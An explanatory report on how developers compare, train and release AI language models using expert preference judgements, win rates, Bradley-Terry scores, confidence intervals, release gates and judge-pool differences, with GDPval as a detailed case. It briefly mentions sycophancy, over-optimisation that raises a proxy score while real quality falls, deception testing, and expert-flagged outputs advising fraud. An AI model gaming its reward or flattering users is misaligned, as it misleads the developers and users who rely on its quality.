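# Expert preference data and online reward signals for comparing, training and releasing AI models

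## What is being compared, and which decisions does it serve?

Companies that build AI language models often release new versions of them. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). Before each release, somebody has to judge whether the new version is better than the old one. Many requests, such as writing a cover letter, have no correct answer to check against, so developers rely on preferences. They can ask knowledgeable people to compare outputs in advance, under written instructions, which produces expert preference data. They can also use signals that arrive while the model trains or runs, such as a user's thumbs-up, the result of a live experiment or a score from another model.

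Developers have to decide whether a candidate model is better than the version now in use, whether training should continue in the direction the current signal points, and whether to release the model to users. They sometimes use the same numbers for all three decisions, but each needs different evidence. A comparison needs a manageable number of judgements that are fair to both models. Training needs a score for every output the model produces along the way, far more than people could read, and the score has to stay meaningful while the model changes in response to it. If it doesn't, the result is over-optimisation, where the developer pushes the model so hard towards a proxy score that the score rises while real quality stalls or falls. A release decision has to consider the worst things the model might do as well as its average answer. It needs a release gate, which is a rule set in advance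 for which results let a model proceed and which block it.

### From candidate to full release

According to OpenAI's May 2025 account of its process, the company tests many small adjustments to the training separately, then combines them into one updated model. Because this combined model is the release candidate, good results for each adjustment do not establish how the candidate will behave.

In offline evaluation, the developer tests the model on collected prompts and judgements before live users see it. OpenAI uses datasets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be.

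Experienced model designers inside OpenAI then spend time with each candidate in what the company calls "vibe checks", looking for problems that the formal tests and live experiments might miss. Other developers bring in outsiders. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* describes how customers tested Claude Opus 4.6 early. The legal AI company Harvey had experienced lawyers try the model on legal tasks and also ran its own benchmark. Another customer, bolt.new, opened a dedicated channel for the test and held back early impressions so that its testers would not bias one another. That precaution is sensible, and it shows how informal this stage is, since a controlled comparison would hide early verdicts by design.

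Safety evaluations also come before any live test. In OpenAI's 2025 process, these were the tests that could block a launch, and they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception were used more to track progress. Much of the pipeline therefore gave people information to weigh but could not itself block a launch. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a check OpenAI has since added, which uses realistic conversation contexts to estimate how often a candidate model would misbehave in use. The check complements targeted evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model fail).

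The next step is a small A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or the new model and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the results are good, it releases the candidate to everyone. OpenAI keeps measuring after the release and can reverse it. It began withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o four days after starting the rollout.

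### Who judges, and when

Arguments about "human" versus "live" feedback tend to confuse the question of who or what judges an output with the question of when it is judged. Three of the possible judges are automatic. A reward model is a model trained to predict human preferences or reactions, which then scores new outputs. A judge model is a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare outputs. A programmed check is ordinary code that tests something definite, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. All three produce an automated reward, a score computed without a person at that moment.

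| Source of the verdict | Before users see the candidate | During training | In live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Compares outputs; tests by hand | Supplies preference pairs | Can review sampled conversations |
| Crowd worker or trained contractor | Compares outputs on held-out prompts | Supplies preference pairs or rankings | Can review sampled conversations |
| User | Tests early, by invitation | Past reactions can become a reward | Clicks, chooses, edits, returns |
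| Reward model | Can rank candidate versions | Scores fresh outputs | Can score logged outputs |
| Judge model | Estimates win rates | Can label pairs or score outputs | Can grade logged outputs |
| Programmed check | Marks tests with known answers | Rewards correct answers | Can flag definite failures |

An "expert" may be someone skilled at labelling or someone who knows a subject such as law. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work behind InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test for spotting harmful outputs and for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. They gave the contractors detailed instructions and answered their questions in a chat room. The screening and support made the contractors experts in the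 labelling task, but not in law or medicine. Harvey's lawyers, by contrast, were experts in law. A claim that "experts preferred the new model" can rest on either kind of expert, and the two are good at noticing different mistakes.

Users differ from both. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers had not written the prompts, so they could misread what the user wanted. Users know what they wanted, but they may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct, particularly if they asked because they did not know.

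Judgements collected at the same stage of development can be used for different purposes. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the *RLHF Book*) reproduces a ChatGPT screen that offered him two completions and asked which he preferred. Some developers train later models on choices like this, while others use them only to compare versions.

### A short history

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and error so that it earns a higher score. Its application to human preferences took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one-to-two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. Non-expert contractors made most of the comparisons, typically in three to five seconds each. A reward model learned to predict people's choices, and its predictions served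 as the score for training the system that played the game or controlled the robot. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method to instructions of all kinds, and labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with the same methods and slight changes in data collection. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and is one of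 several components of model training. *The RLHF Book* identifies reasoning and training on programmed checks as the main areas of current innovation.

### Preference pairs, win rates and scores

A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Labellers often give more detail, for instance on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a binary signal before training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such labels as ground truth, because people make them under instructions and time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

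Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine outputs at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Those pairs are far from independent. When the team shuffled them into the data as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. A dataset built from rankings therefore holds less independent evidence than its number of pairs suggests.

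A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model's output is preferred, with ties counted by a stated rule. If a candidate wins 50 comparisons out of 100, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 60% with each tie counted as half a win, 62.5% with ties dropped, and 50% with ties counted as failures to win. The win rate also depends on the opponent. Stiennon and colleagues measured against human-written summaries, while Ouyang and colleagues chose a baseline model whose performance was near the middle of those they were testing, so a 61% win rate in the first setting is not directly comparable to 61% in the second.

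To get from pairs to scores, most of the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each item a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. If A's score is higher by 0.405, exp(−0.405) ≈ 0.667, and 1/1.667 is 0.60, so A wins 60% of the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that each option has a fixed value to the judge, plus random noise that changes from one occasion to the next, and that the judge picks the option with the higher total. This gives the formula above if the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution.

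The items compared can be single outputs, as in a reward model, or whole models, as in a league table. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who will win. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 3.2 is therefore neither good nor bad by itself. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

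Training a reward model means choosing parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(preferred output wins). If the model scores the preferred output 0.405 higher than the other, the penalty is 0.51, and if it scores it 0.405 lower, the penalty is 0.92. Training lowers the average penalty over all the pairs.

The formula makes some strong assumptions. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the score gaps add up to 0.81 and A must beat C about 69% of the time. But real judges may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity, and no set of single scores can represent this cycle. The formula also implies that errors vanish as the gap grows, whereas people sometimes press the wrong button even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance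 that the person had answered at random. The book *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process. That seems about right, because the model is useful for outputs like those people compared but less trustworthy for outputs unlike them.

### Two meanings of "online"

Product teams use "online" to describe measurements of live use, such as a thumbs-up, a kept edit or a return visit, and experiments on live users, such as A/B tests. In reinforcement learning, "online" describes how the training data are obtained. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines the online setting as one in which the learner gathers data through its own interactions, and the offline setting as one in which it has only a static dataset of past samples. So for language models, online training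 means training on outputs sampled from the current model, and offline training means training on a fixed set of stored outputs.

Neither meaning implies the other. A developer can run online training for weeks without any user seeing the model. It can also collect users' thumbs-up clicks for a year and then train on them offline.

Even within research on training, the meaning of "online" varies, because new outputs do not always come with new judgements. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes an online procedure in which each round collects new feedback on outputs from the updated model. Christiano and colleagues also used "online" for collecting human comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, one Pong-playing system learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely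 long, repetitive rallies. Stiennon and colleagues described their work as offline because labellers received comparisons in large batches, yet their reinforcement learning step scored text that the current model had just written.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, would call that step online. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, the offline method trained directly on a stored set of preference pairs. The online method sampled new outputs during training, but a preference model (a close relative of the reward model) trained on the same pairs judged them, with no human review.

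A reward model trained on expert pairs turns expert data into an automated reward. It can score millions of outputs overnight, but its standard of quality comes from the people who made the pairs, including whatever they overlooked. Comparing "expert data" with "automated rewards" can therefore mean comparing two ways of using the same judgements. The loss from converting judgements into a reward model can be measured. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, while the training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. For outputs similar to those in the training pairs, the reward model predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller would have.

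## How do expert comparisons decide which of two models is better?

To find out whether a candidate model is better than the current one, a developer can give both models the same prompts, show experts each pair of answers, and measure how often the experts prefer the candidate's answer (its win rate). The hard parts are running the test so that the win rate depends only on the models, and collecting enough comparisons to rule out luck.

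OpenAI's GDPval, which compares AI models with human professionals on office work, is a good example because its designers published the procedure in detail, including its weak points. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selected the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, which gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors. Professionals in those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation. In one task, shown on a 2026 conference poster about *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and a file of screenshots into a branded PDF guide to managing reservations.

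Experts then compare the model's file with one that a professional made. To compare two models, a developer would replace the professional's file with the older model's and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

### Choosing the prompts

The prompts should be a random sample of the work that users will give the model. A win rate is an average over prompts, so a different mix of prompts can change it. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. Claude Opus 4.1 led on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 was ahead. A developer whose users want slides and one whose users want plain text could reasonably choose different models from the same data.

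Real requests are also vaguer than test prompts. Experts rated 89% of the public GDPval tasks as well specified. GPT-5 did worse when given prompts cut to 42% of their original length, which left out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. A developer who clarifies user requests before testing may therefore overestimate how well the model will do in use.

### Generating the outputs on equal terms

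Both models should have the same tools and reference files, and comparable computing effort. Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In a later version of *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report that raising the reasoning effort, which is roughly how long a model works on a problem before answering, improved GPT-5's results by up to 6.1 percentage points and those of o3, an older OpenAI model, by up to 4.3. If a developer ran the candidate on high effort and the current model on low, the candidate could appear better even if the two were the same model.

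GDPval did not fully meet this standard. The team collected outputs from Claude, Gemini and Grok through their developers' apps, partly because Claude's app handled files more reliably than its API. They ran OpenAI's models with web search, a code execution tool and preinstalled software libraries. This gave each model a chance to do its best, which is sensible for comparing products, but it makes it impossible to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools.

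The same problem arises when a company compares versions of its own model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives GDPval scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 70.9% for GPT-5.2, but OpenAI ran the newer model at a higher effort setting. Some of the 12-point gain may come from that setting.

Models also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. GDPval sampled each model three times per prompt and had experts grade every sample, which is fairer than choosing one. If a developer picks the best of several outputs by hand, the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer was willing to look through.

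### Hiding the source and shuffling the order

Experts may have opinions about particular companies, so they should not know which model wrote which answer. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the content. They acknowledge that experts may still have guessed which model they were grading, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Rewriting the outputs would have hidden these clues, but it would also have changed what the experts were judging. Two versions of the same company's model are probably harder to tell apart, unless the update changed the model's style.

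The developer should also randomise which answer appears on the left, in case judges favour one side, and shuffle the tasks so that judges' fatigue does not affect one model more than the other. Patwardhan and colleagues let experts decide how many tasks to complete in a session and did not randomise the items.

### Recruiting judges and deciding what a tie means

The judges should be able to tell good work from work that only looks good. GDPval's experts had at least four years of experience in the occupation and 14 on average, and they had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. About one applicant in ten got through. None of the paper's authors graded outputs, which is a useful rule for any company testing its own model. Two experts judging the same output still agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when just one of them calls a tie.

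Evaluators need to decide how to count ties before anyone sees the results. GDPval's headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, scored 47.6%, so experts preferred the human's work in the other 52.4%. If there are any ties, a model that scores 50% loses more often than it wins. A judge who compared two identical documents and called a tie every time would give a score of 100%.

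Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, notes that the public GDPval leaderboard gives both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties figure. Epoch AI's default chart uses the win rate. When comparing two models, it is natural to count each tie as half a win, because equal models then score 50%. The calculations below use that rule.

### Computing the interval over prompts

With one judgment per prompt and few ties, the usual 95% confidence interval is

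p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. A candidate that wins 440 of 800 comparisons has a win rate of 55%, with an interval from 51.6% to 58.4%. The whole interval is above 50%, so luck in drawing the prompts is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

This formula gives too narrow an interval if several experts judge each prompt and the developer counts every judgment separately. Suppose 100 experts judge each of ten prompts, and they unanimously prefer the candidate on six prompts and the other model on four. The candidate wins 600 of the 1,000 judgments, and setting n to 1,000 gives an interval from 57% to 63%. But if the candidate had lost one more prompt, its win rate would have been 50%. Because the judgments cover only ten prompts, the developer has learned very little about the thousands that users will send. Setting n to 10 gives an interval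 from about 30% to 90%, which reflects the developer's uncertainty much better.

The developer can average the judgments on each prompt, then compute the win rate's confidence interval from how much those averages vary between prompts. Another option is the bootstrap. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the judgments on a prompt together, recalculates the win rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these win rates is the confidence interval.

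In GDPval, three experts graded each of the three samples, which gives nine judgments per prompt and 1,980 per model across the 220 public tasks. If all 1,980 were independent, the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% share of wins and ties would be 2.2 points, and the interval would end just below 50%. If the nine judgments on a prompt always agreed, the margin would be 6.6 points and the interval would extend to 54%. The correct margin is somewhere in between, and it determines whether the data can show that the model's share was below half.

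Patwardhan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for agreement between graders by resampling the grades within each sample, keeping the set of tasks fixed. These intervals account for chance variation in the experts' grades but not in which tasks were included in the test. A developer choosing a model for future work needs to account for both.

A judgment on a new prompt usually adds more information than another opinion on an old one. If m experts judge each prompt and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the number of equivalent independent judgments is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.3, for example, 780 judgments, three on each of 260 prompts, are equivalent to about 490 independent ones. The developer would do better to collect one judgment on each of 780 prompts, plus second and third opinions on perhaps 100 of them to measure how much experts disagree. Repeated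 grading made more sense for GDPval because new tasks were expensive; each went through five human reviews on average.

### What human graders found

Models improved rapidly on GDPval, as graded by humans. The best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons in the October 2025 study. That December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, based on verdicts from expert human judges. The *GDPval* poster from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, reports roughly 74% for the top model.

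OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) lists higher GDPval scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but does not name the graders. The GDPval team has also built an automated grader, so these scores may not have come from human graders. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4's 83.0% by 1.9 points. If the grading followed the original design and all 1,980 judgments per model were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.3 points, which is larger than the improvement.

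A test against human professionals also becomes less useful for comparing models once most models beat the professionals. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing a model with an opponent it beats 85% of the time gives about half as much information about its score as comparing it with an equal opponent. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. The results tables in OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, do not include GDPval.

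The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a harder test of the same kind. It uses freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch, while the best model in the GDPval study of the same month won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. How often AI matches professionals evidently depends a great deal on which work the test includes.

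### What experts notice that an answer key misses

GDPval's experts could object to anything in an output, whereas marking in a benchmark with fixed answers covers only what the designers thought to check. The experts had to explain their choices in writing, and the team used a model to sort these explanations by type. Experts faulted 5.4% of GPT-5's outputs for omitting required content, and 8.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Grok 4's. Gemini left out entire requested files in 7.8% of cases. Complaints about factual errors were rarer, at 2.2% to 3.4% across the four models analyzed.

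Few people would have predicted some of the problems. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. No answer key would have listed "no black squares" as a requirement, but any professional would refuse to send such a document to a client. The developer learned what to fix from expert comments, and could not have learned it from a score alone. The team then wrote a prompt telling the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and the win rate rose by five points.

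Experts can also judge how much a mistake matters. Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other professionals to rate how bad its work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3% were "catastrophic", which covered mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In a win rate, a catastrophic answer counts as one loss, the same as an answer that was slightly too short. A developer who uses expert comparisons to approve a release should therefore also collect severity ratings and look at them separately.

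Checking against a fixed answer still has an advantage where a definite answer exists. A programmed check will catch a wrong total in a spreadsheet every time with almost no effort, while an expert who has many other things to check may miss it. The low rate of factual complaints in GDPval is probably partly because the models made few errors and partly because the graders overlooked some.

### How many comparisons are enough?

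The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how small an improvement the developer wants to detect. By convention, developers test at the 5% level with 80% power. At the 5% level, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if the models were equal. With 80% power, if the candidate is better by the amount the developer wants to detect, the test will detect the improvement 80% of the time and miss it 20% of the time.

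If d is the gap between the true win rate and 50%, the required number of independent comparisons is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d² = 1.96 / d²

The 1.96 inside the brackets comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The 1.96 in the final answer matches the first figure only by coincidence. The 0.25 is the variance of a single win-or-lose result when the models are evenly matched. Halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number of comparisons needed. For a true win rate of 60%, d is 0.10 and the developer needs about 200 comparisons, rising to about 780 for 55% and about 4,900 for 52%.

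These figures assume one judgment per prompt and few ties. If 20% of comparisons end in ties and the developer drops them, 780 usable comparisons require 975 in total.

Comparing two models directly also takes far fewer comparisons than measuring each against a third party. Suppose the current model wins 50% of its comparisons with human professionals and the candidate wins 55%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the candidate would also beat the current model 55% of the time, and about 780 direct comparisons would be enough to show it. Testing each model separately against professionals would take around 1,560 comparisons per model, because both win rates contain random error, or four times as many in total. OpenAI compared slide presentations directly, and human raters preferred GPT-5.4's to GPT-5.2's 68.0% of the time.

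### Hours and money

The price of a comparison depends on how long the expert needs to read the two outputs. GDPval comparisons took over an hour on average. An expert's first comparison on a given task took 109 minutes on average, and later ones on the same task were presumably quicker because the expert already knew the files. At the 109-minute average, 780 independent comparisons, each on a new task, would take about 1,420 hours.

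Published pay figures give a rough idea of what expert comparisons cost. OpenAI paid GDPval's contributors at least $40 an hour, and more depending on occupation and experience. Patwardhan and colleagues used median US wages for each occupation to value a 109-minute review at $86. At that rate, 780 reviews would cost about $67,000. They note that these wage estimates probably understate the market rate for people this experienced. The table uses $100 an hour as an illustrative rate for a senior professional and adds a hypothetical five-minute comparison of short chat answers.

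| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Hours at 109 minutes each | Cost at $100 an hour | Hours at 5 minutes each | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 360 | $36,000 | 17 | $1,700 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,420 | $142,000 | 65 | $6,500 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 8,900 | $890,000 | 410 | $41,000 |

For short answers, a developer could afford to test every serious release candidate for a five-point improvement. For tasks as large as GDPval's, the same test costs more than many teams would spend on a routine update, and detecting a two-point improvement would take one person more than four years of full-time work. The original GDPval study compared seven models. At 1,980 judgments per model and one hour per judgment, the grading alone comes to nearly 14,000 hours.

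The table leaves out the cost of preparing the test. A human baseline is particularly expensive. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes to complete each public task, and that time is worth $361 at median wages. At that rate, 780 tasks would cost about $280,000. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can avoid this expense by comparing them directly.

When collecting training data, developers can save money by showing experts only the pairs that seem most informative. Human labels often cost far more than generating extra outputs, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many outputs for each prompt and paying for labels only on selected pairs. In the paper's experiments, this made better use of a given number of labels than common alternatives. But the method is unsuitable for estimating a win rate unless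 the developer corrects for the selection, because a set of close calls would pull the estimate towards 50%, however large the real difference between the models.

### "Better" or "not worse"?

The developer applies a release gate to the win rate and its 95% interval to decide whether to release the candidate model. A superiority gate requires evidence that the candidate is better than the current model, so the lower end of the interval has to be above 50%. A non-inferiority gate only requires evidence that the candidate is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. If the margin is five points, the lower end has to be above 45%.

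The two gates can lead to opposite decisions on the same data. Suppose the candidate wins 408 of 800 comparisons, or 51%, and the interval runs from 47.5% to 54.5%. The superiority gate blocks the release because the candidate may be no better than the current model, or slightly worse. The non-inferiority gate allows the release because a win rate of 45% or lower is very unlikely.

The right gate depends on the reason for the release. If the candidate's only claimed advantage is better answers, the developer should have to show that the answers are better. If it is half the price to run or fixes a security problem, it is enough to show that users will not lose much in quality. A superiority gate would be a poor choice in that case because it would block most cheaper models of equal quality, and the developer would need thousands of comparisons to prove a small but real advantage of two points.

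A candidate can show no significant difference from the current model and still fail a non-inferiority gate. If the candidate had won 51 of 100 comparisons, the interval would run from about 41% to 61%. These data are compatible with a clear decline, so the candidate fails both gates, though a careless developer might report "no significant difference" and release it. A candidate exactly as good as the current model needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin, the same number needed to detect a 55% win rate.

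The developer has to choose the margin, because statistics cannot determine the right one. A win rate of 45% means ten more losses than wins in every hundred comparisons, which might be acceptable for a writing assistant that costs half as much but unacceptable for a tool that drafts medical notes. The developer has to make this choice before seeing the results, since it is easy to justify a wider margin when a candidate has just missed the narrow one.

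A non-inferiority gate can also let quality decline over repeated releases. If a candidate wins 48% of 5,000 comparisons, the interval runs from 46.6% to 49.4%. This whole interval is below 50%, so the experts prefer the current model, but the candidate still passes with a five-point margin because the interval is above 45%. If the developer releases five versions in a row that each win 48% against the one before, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the fifth would win only about 40% against the original, even though every release passed the gate. The developer can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with one fixed older version and applying the same margin to that result.

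## How much does the verdict depend on who judges and how they are asked?

A developer who hired different judges, or asked the same judges to score answers instead of comparing them, might reach a different verdict on the same two models. Even a confidence interval for the win rate that accounts for luck in the choice of prompts doesn't account for the choice of judges.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

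MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models, allows a direct test of whether experts and crowd workers judge differently. Two crowd workers and two experts rated every pair on a five-point scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dataset's creators recruited both groups through Prolific, an online marketplace for paid study participants. The two groups therefore probably differ less than practising lawyers and laypeople do.

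*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the verdicts of the expert and crowd-worker pools. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, which left no majority, so the main analysis used only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. The two pools gave different labels (one answer, the other, or a tie) on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. The 9.2% is only a rough guide, because the share with opposite winners across all the pairs ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling splits within a pool.

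Some of the 9.2% would occur even if expertise made no difference. Suppose that everyone, expert or not, has an 80% chance of preferring answer A to answer B. If two people agree on a winner and two others also agree on one, the two pairs of people will name opposite winners about 11% of the time. MultiPref has only two experts per pair of answers, so it can't show how often one pair of experts would contradict another. Jha's second dataset suggests that this would happen fairly often. On 246 items from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, the benchmark's own authors and a group of recruited experts named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

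### Why the ranking stayed the same

Jha ranked the six models by the experts' labels and then by the crowd workers' labels, and the two rankings were identical.

Suppose changing the pool of judges reverses the verdict on 92 of 1,000 comparisons between two models. If 48 reversals favour model A and 44 favour model B, A gains four wins overall and its win rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, because reversals in opposite directions cancel in an average. All 92 reversals still affect any process that uses the labels individually.

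The cancellation was incomplete, since switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so random differences between individual judges should produce a standard deviation of little more than one point. Because the observed spread is larger, expert and crowd judges probably have somewhat different tastes.

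Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them, and in the right direction. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. Assuming a bell curve, models 4 points apart have about a 6% chance of swapping, and models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance. For a ranking of K models in which each neighbouring pair has a chance q of swapping, the chance that at least one pair swaps is approximately

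1 − (1 − q)^(K−1)

If six models are spread evenly over the range in MultiPref, neighbouring models are 4.0 points apart, and the probability that a change in the pool of judges changes the rank of at least one model is 0.28. With ten models over the same range, the gap is 2.2 points, the chance that any two neighbours swap places rises to about 20%, and the probability that at least one model changes rank is 0.86.

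These estimates come from one author and from shifts measured on six models, and they assume that the models' scores are evenly spaced. The actual gaps in MultiPref were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and with those gaps the same method gives a probability of about 0.6 that the ranking changes. Jha supports the 0.28 estimate by resampling the items, which reordered the models in 28% of samples. But resampling items varies the prompts and keeps the same judges, so the match looks like a coincidence. The 0.28 also conflicts with Jha's 38% chance that the two models 0.8 points apart switch places, because any such switch changes the whole ranking. The exact probabilities deserve little weight, but rankings are clearly more likely to change when the models' scores are closer together.

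A large lead between two models is fairly likely to survive a change of pool like this one. By Jha's estimate, models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks. Very close rankings can depend on a few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing the most influential 0.003% of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built on crowdsourced comparisons, could change which model came first. Rankings from MT-Bench were more robust, which they attribute to its expert judges and carefully written prompts. It would be sensible for a developer to treat a lead of a point or two as a tie and choose on price, speed or safety.

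Reward models are more exposed to differences between pools because they train on individual labels. Jha expects reward models to inherit these differences but tested only judge models, which agreed slightly more with the crowd than with the experts. Training a reward model also averages the labels to some extent, since it fits one scoring rule to thousands of pairs. Scattered errors partly cancel, but consistent ones remain. If one pool tends to prefer longer answers, the reward model will learn to score them higher, and a model trained against it will learn to write longer answers.

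### When the pools want different things

Adding more judges does not help if experts and general readers consistently prefer different answers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short literary excerpts, some written by trained writers and others by AI models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI writing. The reported odds ratios imply that the trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%.

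The general readers barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the trained readers scored 0.41. There were still enough general readers to make their overall preference statistically clear. Hiring more people would have made each group's overall preference more certain, but it would not have brought the two groups closer to agreeing.

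The gap between trained and general readers also depended on the model. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI's writing, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the gap between expert and lay verdicts on writing quality similarly shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. It suggests that the extra training removed the clichés and awkward phrasing that experts had used to recognise AI text. A developer therefore can't measure the gap once and use it to correct the results for every later model.

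### Scoring an answer or choosing between two

Experts can also score each answer separately against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring and pairwise comparison with 51 lawyers and 30 tasks from a set compiled by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to each task at three intended levels of quality, following prompts that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" depth, precision, completeness and similar qualities. Each lawyer alternated between scoring three answers to one task against Harvey's expert-written rubric and comparing three answers to the next task in pairs, so no lawyer used both formats on the same task.

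| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring against a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Single judgments matching the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Match with the intended order after pooling (1 = perfect, 0 = none) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

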